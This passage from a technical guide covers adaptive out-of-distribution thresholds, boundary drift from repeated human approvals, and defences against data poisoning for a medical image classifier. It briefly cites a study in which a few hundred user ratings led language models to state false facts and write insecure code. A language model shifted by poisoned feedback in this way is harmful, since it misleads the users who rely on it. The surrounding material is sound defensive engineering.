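Vishwakarma and colleagues start with an infinitely high threshold, so a person reviews every input. As reviewers confirm OOD inputs, the program stores their scores. It can then estimate the wrong acceptance rate at any candidate threshold, including ones it has never used, by counting the stored OOD scores above it. Once the system starts accepting inputs without review, the program gives OOD inputs found by the random audit a weight of $1/p$, as before.

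The estimate alone is not a safe basis for the threshold. If the program picks the lowest threshold whose estimated rate is under 5%, it will tend to pick one whose estimate happens to be too low. The program therefore adds a margin $\psi_t$, which depends on the data up to time $t$, and chooses

$$\hat{\lambda}_t = \min\left\{\lambda : \widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}_t(\lambda) + \psi_t \le \alpha\right\}$$

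where $\alpha$ is the limit on wrong acceptances. Taking the lowest permitted threshold accepts as many known inputs as possible. Since the wrong acceptance rate can only fall as the threshold rises, a binary search finds it quickly.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be too narrow here. It has a 5% chance of being wrong each time the program calculates it, which happens after every input. Over thousands of checks, an unlucky run of low scores would almost certainly make an unsafe threshold look safe. The interval has to be wide enough to hold for all candidate thresholds and all checks at once.

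The observations also aren't independent, because past results determine which inputs people review. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the running error of the estimate is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. The law of the iterated logarithm, a known result about martingales, then gives a margin that is valid at all times. This margin is only slightly wider than an ordinary interval, because the factor that widens it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size.

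In the experiments, the version without a margin exceeded the 5% limit, while the version with the margin stayed within it. A third version used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that is valid only for a single check. It also stayed within the limit but took longer to approach the best threshold.

### What the margin costs

The margin formula with a full proof is so cautious that neither study used it in experiments. The practical version in ASAT, Yamada and colleagues' method, is

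$$\psi = 0.65\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left[\log\log(0.75\,c\,N) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of OOD inputs found so far, counting the audit weights, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the margin ever fails. The factor $c$ equals 1 while people review everything and rises when some OOD inputs come from the audit.

The system can't accept any inputs until the margin is no larger than the limit. For a 5% limit and a 5% failure probability, this takes about 820 confirmed OOD inputs. With $N = 820$, the bracketed terms are 1.86 and 3.00, so the margin is $0.65\sqrt{(1.86 + 3.00)/820} \approx 0.050$. If a fifth of inputs are OOD, reviewers must check about 4,100 inputs before the system can answer one on its own. At the earlier example's 10,000 inputs a month, that takes about 12 days.

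At that point the margin uses up the whole 5%, so the threshold must be above every OOD score seen. The threshold falls as the margin shrinks. In the bell-curve simulation, with a 20% audit, the margin is about 3.3 percentage points after 2,000 OOD inputs. The estimated wrong acceptance rate can therefore be at most 1.7%, and the system accepts about 77% of known inputs. After 10,000 OOD inputs, the margin is 1.6 points and known acceptance is about 85%, below the possible 89%.

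The start-up period is much longer when OOD inputs are rare. The table compares this calculation with the times Vishwakarma and colleagues measured in simulation. They used a narrower margin, with 0.5 in place of 0.65 and a failure probability of 20%.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs reviewed first, calculated with ASAT's margin | Inputs reviewed first, measured by Vishwakarma and colleagues |
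|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,100 | 1,770 |
| 10% | 8,200 | 3,549 |
| 5% | 16,400 | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 32,800 | 14,167 |

A team can't shorten this period by adding OOD images from a public dataset, because the estimate has to describe the OOD inputs that the team's own system receives.

A better margin might shorten the wait. If a team sets the threshold only once, at the highest score among 59 randomly collected OOD inputs, it can be 95% confident that less than 5% of other OOD inputs score higher, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Part of the difference between 59 and 820 comes from checking continuously instead of once. Much of the rest comes from the form of the margin, which is as wide for rare events as for common ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose their constants by simulating tosses of a fair coin, whose results vary far more than those of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.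 A margin designed for low rates should allow an earlier start, although neither study tested one.

These calculations also assume that reviewers make no errors. About 3,280 of the first 4,100 inputs are ID. If reviewers mislabel 1% of those as OOD, they add about 33 false OOD inputs, many with the high scores of typical ID inputs. These make up 3.9% of all inputs labeled OOD, which leaves only about one percentage point below the limit for real wrong acceptances and the margin together. Reviewers would have to check far more inputs before the system could accept most ID inputs. If reviewers instead mislabel OOD inputs as ID, the estimated rate of wrong acceptances is too low, and the real rate can exceed the limit.

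### Refitting the score as well

With a fixed score, adjusting the threshold can't separate known and foreign inputs any better than the score already does. ASAT also learns a new score from the confirmed OOD inputs. The score is a small two-layer network that takes the classifier's last internal features as input, so the classifier itself doesn't change. Training looks for a score $g$ and a threshold $\lambda$ that minimise

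$$-\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}(g,\lambda) + 1.5\,\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}(g,\lambda)$$

The two terms are smoothed versions of the known and wrong acceptance rates, in which an input close to the threshold counts as partly accepted. Without smoothing, a tiny change in the network would usually affect neither rate, so the rates would provide no useful gradient for training.

This training rewards a low wrong acceptance rate but doesn't enforce the limit, so ASAT discards the threshold it learned and finds a new one with Vishwakarma and colleagues' method. This step turned out to be necessary, because when Yamada and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network on the same kind of data and used its predictions directly, its wrong acceptance rate exceeded 5%.

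ASAT keeps the old score unless the new one accepts a clearly larger share of in-distribution (ID) examples. The required gain depends on how many ID examples are available for the comparison. With 10,000 examples and a 5% failure probability, it is 3.8 percentage points.

Because its ID data stay fixed, ASAT can sharpen the boundary around known inputs but can't expand what counts as known. For example, it learns nothing when a dermatologist clears a wrongly flagged melanoma image from a new camera. The estimated acceptance rate for known inputs also comes from the fixed data, so it may be too high if those inputs have drifted, as in Balachandran's experiments.

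A team that widens a classifier's scope also has to change the data used to set the threshold. Suppose 300 of 2,000 stored OOD inputs are basal cell carcinomas and the classifier now covers that class. If the team leaves them in the OOD data, the program that sets the threshold will count correct acceptances of carcinomas as errors and raise the threshold to prevent them. The team should move those 300 inputs out of the OOD data and recalculate the threshold, with a wider margin because only 1,700 OOD inputs remain.

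### How well adaptive thresholds worked

In Yamada and colleagues' main tests on CIFAR-10, both adaptive methods kept wrong acceptances below 5% while the source of OOD inputs stayed the same. ASAT did worse than the fixed score at first, because its wider margin delayed the first automatic acceptance, but it eventually accepted more known inputs than the best a fixed score could achieve at that limit. When both methods started from the energy score, ASAT improved known acceptance by over 40%.

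A simulation with bell-curve scores shows how the limit affects the result. A fifth of inputs were OOD, and each run lasted 100,000 inputs.

| Limit on wrong acceptances | Inputs before the first automatic acceptance | Known acceptance at the end | Best possible known acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

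With a 5% limit, the start came after only about 500 OOD inputs, so the margin in this simulation must have been narrower than in the calculation above. Either way, the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the limit requires roughly four times as many OOD inputs. A clinic that wants a 1% limit can expect to review nearly everything for a long time.

Auditing 5% of accepted inputs instead of 20% lowered the final known acceptance only slightly, from 87.4% to 86.8%, and reduced the number of inputs people labelled from 46,229 to 36,235. Even with the smaller audit, people had to review more than a third of all inputs. The 20,000 OOD inputs account for most of that work, and no threshold can reduce it much without accepting more OOD inputs.

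### Why each new score needs fresh data

Yamada and colleagues tested a different version of ASAT from the one they proved safe. In the tests, they estimated how often OOD inputs would be wrongly accepted under a new score by using all the OOD inputs collected so far, including those used to train the score. A model's scores on its own training examples are misleadingly good, so the estimate, and therefore the threshold, can be too low.

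The version with a proven guarantee sets the new score's threshold using only OOD inputs that arrive after that score has finished training. Until there are enough of them, the old score stays in service with its own threshold. If the distribution of OOD inputs doesn't change, the rate of wrongly accepted OOD inputs stays under the limit with the chosen probability, even though the program replaces the score repeatedly.

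This safeguard limits how often a team can update. Even with the practical margin, each replacement score needs about 820 new OOD inputs, or about 12 days' worth in the running example. The tested version refitted its score after every 100 OOD inputs at first, then every 500, and later every 1,000.

The proof also requires the cautious margin. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a 5% limit and a 5% failure probability, that margin requires about 33,000 OOD inputs before the first automatic acceptance, 40 times as many as the practical margin. At 2,000 OOD inputs a month, the clinic would review everything for more than a year. The experiments are good evidence that the practical version works on benchmark images, but it doesn't have the mathematical guarantee. Yamada and colleagues say they don't yet know why reusing the training inputs worked so well.

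The same separation matters for known inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting deliberately altered images, divides its normal data into three parts. The first trains the components of the score, the second converts their outputs to a common scale, and the third sets the threshold once the score is final. With 99 examples in the third part, a threshold at the fifth-lowest familiarity score accepts at least 95% of future known inputs on average. This holds only if the future inputs come from the same source as the examples. A new set of examples is needed whenever the classifier, camera or patient population changes.

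New data can still give a misleading threshold if they aren't representative. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studies systems that either decide a case or escalate it to a person, with a guaranteed level of performance. In these systems, the most recent labels come disproportionately from difficult cases, because those are the ones the system escalated.

In that study, when a change made the model worse, reselecting the threshold at regular intervals met the promised standard more often than any retraining strategy, but required more reviews. Even so, the best strategy fell short in 37% of the intervals after one such change. The paper concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model after a decline that large. A clinic should likewise set a point at which it stops adjusting the threshold and investigates the classifier.

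### When the foreign inputs change

The wrong acceptance rate at a given threshold changes only if the mix of OOD inputs changes, not if the known inputs change or OOD inputs become more common. When the average OOD score in the simulation rises from −6 to −5, a threshold that accepted 5% of OOD inputs accepts 8%. The program detects this change only after a delay, because most of its stored OOD scores come from the old inputs.

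Both methods therefore estimate the rate from a window of only the most recent OOD inputs. A short window drops old inputs sooner, but its margin can never become very small. The table uses ASAT's practical margin with $c = 1$ and a 5% failure probability. The last column assumes 2,000 OOD inputs a month.

| OOD inputs in the window | Smallest margin | Highest estimated rate allowed under a 5% limit | Time until the old inputs are gone |
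|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1 points | 2.9% | 2.5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 3.5% | 5 months |
| 15,000 | 1.2 points | 3.8% | 7.5 months |

Yamada and colleagues changed the OOD inputs halfway through some of their tests. Both ASAT and the fixed score broke the 5% limit for a while when the new inputs were harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than the old ones, but not when they were easier. ASAT's violations were larger at first because its score had become specialised in rejecting the old OOD inputs. It then recovered quickly and accepted more known inputs than the fixed score. A clinic that refits its score therefore gets better performance on familiar kinds of OOD input but faces a greater risk when a new kind appears.

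Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried restarting. If the estimated wrong acceptance rate exceeds the limit even after subtracting the margin, their program declares a change, empties the window and sends everything to people again. This stops the wrong acceptances at once but repeats the start-up period. In their comparison, a window of 10,000 was a good compromise. With a window of 5,000, the program detected the change earlier but never reached the best threshold, and with no window, it detected the change later.

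None of these methods can prevent violations that occur between a change and its detection, and the time to detection depends on the size of the audit sample. The tests covered only new kinds of foreign input, and Yamada and colleagues leave changes in conditions, such as noise or resolution, to future work.

### Recalibrating after every addition to memory

The clearest test of resetting a threshold after each addition comes from *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), which studied a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. At each step, the system looks up similar expert demonstrations in a memory and uses them to choose an action. A small added network predicts how far that action is from what an expert would do. If the predicted error exceeds a threshold, an expert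 chooses the action instead.

The system then adds the expert's corrections to its memory, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The next time the robot reaches the same position, the system may retrieve different demonstrations, which changes both the action and the predicted error. The old threshold therefore no longer guarantees the specified success rate, so Liu and colleagues reset the threshold after every batch of corrections, using a fresh set of tasks.

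They test ten candidate thresholds by running the robot through the same calibration tasks with each. For each threshold, they compute the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. The threshold passes only if this probability is below $\delta/10$. Dividing by ten keeps the chance that any unsafe threshold passes below $\delta$. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests to the expert.

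Suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate, $\delta$ is 5%, and there are 200 calibration tasks. A threshold passes if the robot fails at most 25 tasks, or 12.5%. If the team plans to recalibrate repeatedly, it has to divide $\delta$ among the rounds, which lowers the maximum to 23 failures for four rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability that every round meets the limit is then at least 95%, provided that each round's calibration tasks are new and come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

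Their system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. In the twelfth, it succeeded in 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%. In a further experiment, success rose and requests to the expert fell as the memory grew. The best threshold changed differently across task groups, so a fixed adjustment could not have replaced recalibration.

These results warrant some caution. In the three task groups with an 80% target, the robot failed 17% to 21% of the evaluation tasks, whereas a threshold should pass calibration only if at most 12.5% of tasks fail. This may be because the calibration tasks were easier, which would weaken the guarantee. The study also used a trained program as the expert, so it doesn't show what happens when human experts make mistakes.

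A larger calibration set mainly saved the expert's time. The system asked for help at 55.1% of steps with 50 tasks and 45.9% with 400, while average success stayed near 72%. With a small set, only very cautious thresholds can pass, because a 20% failure limit allows at most 2 failures in 50 tasks.

Recalibrating a robot takes many runs because an early action changes what happens later, so each threshold needs its own runs. Testing ten thresholds on 200 tasks takes 2,000 runs per round. A classifier's threshold doesn't affect which picture arrives next, so a clinic can score one set of labelled pictures once and use those scores to test every threshold.

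## How repeated additions shift what counts as in-distribution

A team can reset the threshold after every update, meet its error targets each time and still end up with a system that accepts inputs nobody meant it to handle. The team measures errors against the current labels, and every approval expands the range of inputs labeled as known. After enough approvals, the acceptance region may have moved a long way without anyone deciding to move it. This boundary drift can happen even when reviewers are careful and honest.

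### Five reasonable approvals

Suppose each input is a single number. The known examples run from 0 to 10, and the detector accepts anything within 1 of a known example, so its upper limit is 11. The detector flags an input of 11.2. The reviewer sees that it is only 1.2 from a known example and approves it, which moves the limit to 12.2. The next flagged input is 12.4, again 1.2 from the nearest known example, and the reviewer approves that too.

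| Approved value | Distance to nearest known example | Distance to nearest original example | Upper limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| 12.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 13.4 |
| 13.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| 14.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| 16.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 17.0 |

After five approvals, the limit has risen from 11 to 17, and the accepted range is 50% wider. The reviewer followed the same rule throughout, approving anything about 1.2 from a known example, but would have rejected 16.0 under that rule on the first day.

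In the skin-lesion system, the chain might consist of melanomas photographed with the clinic's camera, then a newer camera, then a good phone, then an old phone in a dim room. If the scope is defined only as "photographs of skin lesions", every picture fits it, even though the developers tested the classifier only on photographs from the clinic's camera.

Repeated additions can gradually extend what counts as in-distribution only if there are intermediate cases to add. Few images look partway between a melanoma and a burn, so approving odd-looking melanomas is unlikely to lead the system to accept images of burns. Lighting, focus and camera quality vary continuously, so a system can probably drift into new conditions more easily than into unrelated classes.

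Widening the region also makes errors harder to find. After the third approval, the detector accepts a foreign input at 14 without showing it to anyone. Because feedback is one-sided, only an audit would find this error. A system that labels its own data could also store an accepted input of 12.1 after the first approval, which would raise the limit to 13.1 without any review.

How far one approval moves the boundary depends on the detector. Suppose another detector stores only the average of 1,000 known examples, which is 5, and accepts anything within 6 of it. Its upper limit is also 11, but the same five approvals raise the average to just 5.04 and the limit to 11.04. This detector barely drifts, but the reviewers' decisions also have almost no effect on it, so it would still flag the next input of 11.2.

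### A threshold that follows the additions

Drift can also come from the threshold, even if the score never changes. Suppose a team sets the threshold at 0.72 to accept 95% of its 1,000 calibration examples, leaving 50 below it. Reviewers then clear 100 flagged inputs, all of which scored below 0.72, and the team adds them to the calibration set.

Now 150 of the 1,100 examples score below 0.72, but a threshold that accepts 95% of them leaves only 55 below it. If the 150 scores are evenly spread between 0.60 and 0.72, the new threshold is about 0.64. Foreign inputs that score between 0.64 and 0.72 now pass. Next month, the reviewers see only inputs that score below 0.64, and each one they clear lowers the threshold further.

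The threshold shifts because the calibration set is unrepresentative: it includes the cleared inputs but not the known inputs the detector accepted. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs flags the other 5%, so 100 cleared inputs correspond to 2,000 known inputs, of which it accepted 1,900. If the team adds those 1,900 as well, 150 of 3,000 examples, or exactly 5%, score below 0.72, and the threshold stays where it was. A team that audits only 5% of accepted inputs can get the same result by counting each confirmed known input from the audit 20 times.

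Vishwakarma and colleagues set the threshold to keep wrong acceptances under a limit, which avoids this problem but still depends on the reviewers' labels. If reviewers start to label borderline foreign inputs as known, those inputs leave the OOD data. They tend to have the highest scores of the foreign inputs, so the estimated wrong acceptance rate falls and the program lowers the threshold.

### Reviewers who judge by precedent

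In the chain of five approvals, the reviewer compared each input with the nearest known example, usually the one approved just before. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, found in three experiments that people reason this way. According to *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014), participants learned, for example, that an area with 224 species of large animals had qualified for protected status, and judged whether an area with 179 species should qualify too. People tended to put similar cases in the same category. They at first kept dissimilar cases apart, but reconsidered after learning that an intermediate case, similar to the one they had rejected, had also qualified.

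Treating an intermediate case as a precedent can be sensible if a court or a planning authority decided it, because the decision is evidence of where that authority sets the limit. In an update loop, though, the precedent is often the reviewers' own earlier approval, which provides no new information about what the developers tested or meant to cover.

Seeing one picture can also briefly bias how a reviewer perceives the next. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed 13 radiologists a series of artificial lesions, each laid over part of a mammogram for half a second. After each one, the radiologists adjusted a second shape to match what they had seen. On average, their answers shifted 13% towards the previous lesion. The effect occurred only between similar lesions and extended over about ten seconds, so one week's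 pictures can't bias the next week's judgments in this way. But if a review program groups similar pictures to save time, each may look more like the previous one than it is. Shuffling the queue would reduce this bias.

A reviewer's standard can also change with the mix of inputs. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes a finding by Levari and colleagues that people started calling more purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. As a detector improves, known inputs become rarer among those it flags, so reviewers might start calling more borderline inputs known.

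Lyu and colleagues looked for this effect in medical images by asking novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, they lowered the share of blast cells from 50% to 20%. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed much. With feedback after each answer, people became more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell once such cells were rare. In the introduction to their meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in other applied tasks, where withholding feedback removed the reluctance but didn't reliably make people more willing to report the rare item. The evidence that rarity alone makes medical reviewers approve too much is therefore weak. If a team gives feedback on hidden test items that are nearly all foreign, its reviewers may become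 too reluctant to approve known inputs.

A changed standard can also persist after its cause is gone. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, novices who had received feedback first stayed strict in the next part, even though half the cells were blast cells again and the feedback had stopped. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, reports such persistent effects for decisions about skin lesions. *Motor memories of object dynamics are categorically organized* notes that research on categories has found a related effect: when something changes gradually, the point at which people switch labels can depend on the direction of the change. A team can check for these effects by giving a second reviewer the same borderline pictures in random order, mixed with original examples.

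These experiments make the chain of approvals psychologically plausible, but none of them followed reviewers through months of real updates, so they don't show how often it happens or how far it goes.

### How far additions can move an average

For detectors based on an average, mathematics can answer the question of how far. Kloft and Laskov (2010) work out the worst case in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector stores the mean of $n$ known examples and accepts any input within a radius $r$ of it. Every accepted input $x$ then joins the data and moves the mean $c$:

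$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

An accepted input is at most $r$ from the mean, so it can move the mean by at most $r/n$. If the detector keeps all its data, $n$ grows with every addition and each one counts for less than the last. If it keeps a fixed window of $n$ examples, each addition counts as much as the one before. Let $D_i$ be the distance the mean has moved after $i$ additions, measured in radii. The two limits are

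$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right) \quad \text{(all data kept)}, \qquad D_i \le \frac{i}{n} \quad \text{(fixed window)}$$

The second limit assumes that the detector makes room by removing an average example, but it also holds in expectation if the detector removes a random one. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $i = 5{,}000$, the mean can move 1.79 radii if the detector keeps everything and 5 radii if it uses a window. Moving the mean 5 radii would take more than 147,000 additions if the detector kept everything.

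Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule that removes the stored example most similar to the new one. This should preserve variety, but in simulations the mean still moved in proportion to the number of additions. When the data had many dimensions, as image features do, the mean moved faster than with the simpler rules.

The same arithmetic also slows useful learning when a detector keeps everything. If the clinic replaces its camera and all its pictures shift by the same amount, a detector with a window of the latest 1,000 pictures adapts fully after 1,000 new ones. A detector that keeps its original 1,000 pictures has by then moved only half the distance to the new ones. If its archive holds 100,000 pictures, it has moved about 1% of the distance, and it will go on flagging ordinary pictures for years. No setting makes the detector follow legitimate change quickly and everything else slowly,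 because the same update formula applies to both. The larger window that Kloft and Laskov suggest as a compromise slows the response to both.

These limits assume that every addition pushes in the same direction. Additions made in good faith usually push in different directions and partly cancel out. But a slow trend, such as cameras improving every year, can push steadily in one direction even when no one intends harm.

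### Limiting what one source can add

A cap on each source's share of the additions gives much stronger protection. Suppose one source supplies a share $\nu$ of all additions and the rest keep coming from the original distribution. The source can push the mean forward, but the other additions pull it back, and the pull grows with the distance. The two balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so on average the mean can never move farther than

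$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

At 10%, this is 0.11 radii, however long the source continues. The table compares the limits for a detector that starts with 1,000 examples.

| Additions | All data kept | Fixed window | Fixed window, one source capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 1.79 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 3.04 | 20 | 0.11 |

Whether a movement of 0.11 radii is safe depends on how close the dangerous inputs are. Kloft and Laskov tested their formula on recorded requests to a web server and 20 types of known attack, which lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, a hostile source would have to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack, to make the detector accept it. In a simulation of the type that required 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so the formula was quite accurate. A 10% cap would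 have stopped 15 of the 20 types, and a 5% cap all of them. Basal cell carcinomas that resemble melanomas may be just as close to the boundary, so a clinic would need to measure that distance before choosing a cap.

The cap works only while ordinary inputs keep joining the data. If the region moves so far that the detector starts to reject them, they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit false alarms. If the detector flags too many ordinary inputs, the system loads an earlier safe version and stops updating. With a 10% cap and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the mean can move at most 0.12 radii on average.

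The percentage cap does much less for a detector that compares inputs with individual examples. In the chain at the start of this section, five additions to a known set of 1,000 would be only half a percent of the data, yet they moved the limit by 6. In large neural networks too, the number of additions can matter more than their share of the data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that learn from user ratings, cites such a finding by Souly and colleagues. A team should therefore limit the number of additions from each source as well as the percentage.

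### What human review changes in these limits

Kloft and Laskov's detector learns from every input it accepts, without verification. With human review, a person has to approve each example before the classifier learns from it.

But review also removes the automatic limit on how far an addition can be from the mean, so the reviewers' judgment has to replace it. Without review, the detector rejects any input more than one radius from the mean, so it can't be added. Reviewers mostly see inputs that the detector rejected. If they approve inputs up to three radii away, each addition can move the mean three times as far, and the limits that apply without a false-alarm rule triple.

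That judgment is weakest when each item looks plausible alone. A reviewer who sees 14.8 next to 13.6 has no reason to object, and a second reviewer shown the same pair will probably agree. Independent reviewers catch mislabelled inputs, but not correctly labelled ones that add to an unwanted trend, unless someone shows them the trend.

### Manipulated submissions

Someone who wants a system to accept certain inputs could try to exploit this weakness. The danger is greater than in a model trained once because the system keeps its stored examples. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes a store of replay examples as trusted data that the program uses at every later update, so one corrupted entry can keep doing damage.

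Hillel and colleagues found that a few hundred ratings from one ordinary user could change a language model's behaviour for everyone. In simulated training, such ratings caused two small models to state false facts and write insecure code, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A skin-lesion classifier learns differently, but a team that checks only overall accuracy could miss a targeted change in the same way.

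Theory suggests that no program can reliably tell manipulated data from a legitimate change using the data alone. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from successive batches, with a penalty that keeps each new version close to the last. It proves that if someone can manipulate a constant share of the batches and shift the data consistently in one direction, no choice of penalty can guarantee in general that the model converges to a good solution. The manipulated batches look statistically the same as a legitimate change. A reviewer may have information that the data don't contain, such as that the clinic bought a new camera.

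Bad batches can be detected if there are only a few of them. A large change between two versions of the model may come from a bad batch or from a good batch that corrects an earlier bad one, so Hu and Duan's check compares two successive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the result is too large, the program rejects the batch and leaves the model unchanged. They prove that with this check the model still converges, however large the manipulation in each bad batch. Many standard defences instead look for a small number of odd examples within a batch. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes most of these defences as unsuited to models that learn in stages, because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad.

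In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the damage from an attacker who watches every update and adapts. In tests with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, every attack they tried did less damage than this limit. Developers can use the limit to choose how strongly each new example changes the model, giving up some ordinary performance for more resistance to attack. The calculation covers averages and linear classifiers, including a linear model on top of features from a fixed pretrained network. Bose and colleagues leave the training of deep networks to future work.

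### Rejecting additions that make results worse

A simpler defence, *Reject on Negative Impact*, trains the model with and without each proposed example and discards the example if adding it makes results on held-out data noticeably worse. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in a test on a spam filter, this defence identified every attack email without flagging any legitimate mail.

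*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) notes that the method needs enough labelled data for a held-out set and a starting model trained on clean data. It also takes one extra round of training per example, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out, and its success depends on how much harm the team tolerates. For a detector that only stores examples, the extra training takes little compute, since the program can add an example, rescore the held-out inputs and remove the example. But the spam result doesn't show that the method stops a determined opponent, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that better attacks get past filters of this general type.

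The test can also miss drift caused by honest approvals when it is applied one example at a time. If the held-out set contains only known values from 0 to 10, the detector accepts all of them after each of the five approvals, so every approval seems harmless. The held-out set must include foreign inputs just outside the intended region. With a foreign example at 14, the test would reject the third approval, which raises the limit from 13.4 to 14.6.

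The choice of baseline version matters just as much. Suppose the team tolerates a rise of one percentage point in the rate of wrong acceptances, and each addition raises it by half a point. If the team compares each version with the one just before it, every addition passes, and after ten additions the rate has risen by five points. If the team instead compares each version with the last one that somebody approved as a whole, the third addition fails.

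### When a wider region is justified

An acceptance region can grow for good reason. The clinic may want its system to handle phone pictures, and adding a series of approved examples is a natural way to get there. Planned expansion and drift could produce the same final region. The difference is whether someone with authority over the scope statement reviewed and approved the *cumulative* change.

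That person needs to see the whole change at once. In the number example, they are deciding whether a system built for 0 to 10 should now answer everything up to 17. The screen should show 16.0 next to the original examples and leave out the four steps between them, since Corner and colleagues' experiments suggest that seeing those steps would make 16.0 seem more acceptable. It should also show some unreviewed inputs that the new version would accept, because the region extends beyond the examples anyone approved.

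If the owner of the scope statement agrees, the team records the new limits and collects enough examples to test the classifier in the added range. Five examples between 10 and 17 are too few to estimate its accuracy there reliably. The team then uses the approved version as the baseline for measuring later changes. If the owner disagrees, the team removes the additions that fall outside the existing scope. It can do this only if it has recorded when each example was added and who approved it.

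Drift can also make the in-distribution region too small, if each confirmed out-of-distribution example causes the detector to reject a few more known inputs. Reviewers at least see those inputs, but the region can still shrink over time without anyone deciding that it should.

### Signs to track

The most direct sign is a change in results on the sentinel set, a fixed collection of inputs that every version must reject, or must accept. *Sentinel acceptance* is the share of the must-reject inputs that the current version accepts. In the number example, suppose the team chose 12, 14 and 16 as must-reject sentinels at the start. The detector would accept 12 after the first approval, 14 after the third and 16 after the fifth, so the team would have a warning after one approval. Because the sentinels never change, a new result can't come from a different mix of test inputs.

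The team should watch the sentinels' scores as well as the accept-or-reject result. If a sentinel carcinoma's score rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and the threshold is 0.70, the system still rejects it, but the score has moved four fifths of the way to the threshold. Sentinels must stay out of the training data, the example stores and the calibration set. They reveal shifts only toward the kinds of input they represent. The team can add foreign inputs found in audits as a new dated group and keep the old groups unchanged. If the clinic adds basal cell carcinoma to its scope, the sentinels for that cancer move from the must-reject group to the must-accept group, and the record should show who made that decision.

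A second measurement is each addition's distance from the original data. If $M_0$ is the original known set and $f_0$ is the feature extractor from the first version, the distance for a new example $x$ is

$$d_0(x) = \min_{m \in M_0} \lVert f_0(x) - f_0(m) \rVert$$

Both $M_0$ and $f_0$ must stay fixed until someone approves a new baseline. In the chain, the distance to the nearest *current* example was 1.2 for every addition, so monitoring it would not have revealed the shift, while $d_0$ rose from 1.2 to 6.0. A team can use $d_0$ to set a firm limit by requiring the scope owner's approval for any addition with $d_0$ above 2. The reviewer could then have approved 11.2 but not 12.4, and the upper limit could never exceed 13 without the owner's agreement, however many additions the reviewer approved. A small $d_0$ isn't proof that an addition is harmless, because the old features may describe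 a new kind of picture poorly.

The *flag rate*, the share of inputs that the detector sends to people, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs a month, it was 23%. It would fall to 21% if the system improved and false alarms dropped from 400 to 200, but also if the system became more dangerous and wrong acceptances rose from 100 to 300. Auditing 5% of accepted inputs can help distinguish these cases, since it would find about 5 foreign inputs if the system had improved and 15 if it had become more dangerous. The flag rate can also change because the incoming pictures change, so the team should also run each version on the same stored inputs.

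Finally, the team should count approvals by reviewer and by source. In the example, reviewers approve 400 of 2,300 flagged inputs, or 17%. If one reviewer sees 575 of them, chosen at random, that reviewer's approval rate will normally be within about 3 percentage points of 17%. A rate of 25% would be very unlikely to happen by chance and would justify a second look at the reviewer's decisions. If the program doesn't assign inputs at random, a high rate may only mean that the reviewer received more known inputs.

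A source might be a clinic, a device or a user account. If one clinic sends 5% of the inputs but accounts for 40% of the approved additions, it may have bought a new camera, or someone there may be submitting unusual pictures on purpose. The team can't determine the reason from the count alone, but they can ask the clinic before the examples go into the next version.

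## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

Adding the approved examples and resetting the threshold produces a candidate version. The team should keep the old version in service until the candidate passes its tests, and keep a copy of the old version afterwards in case the candidate fails in use.

### What a candidate has to pass

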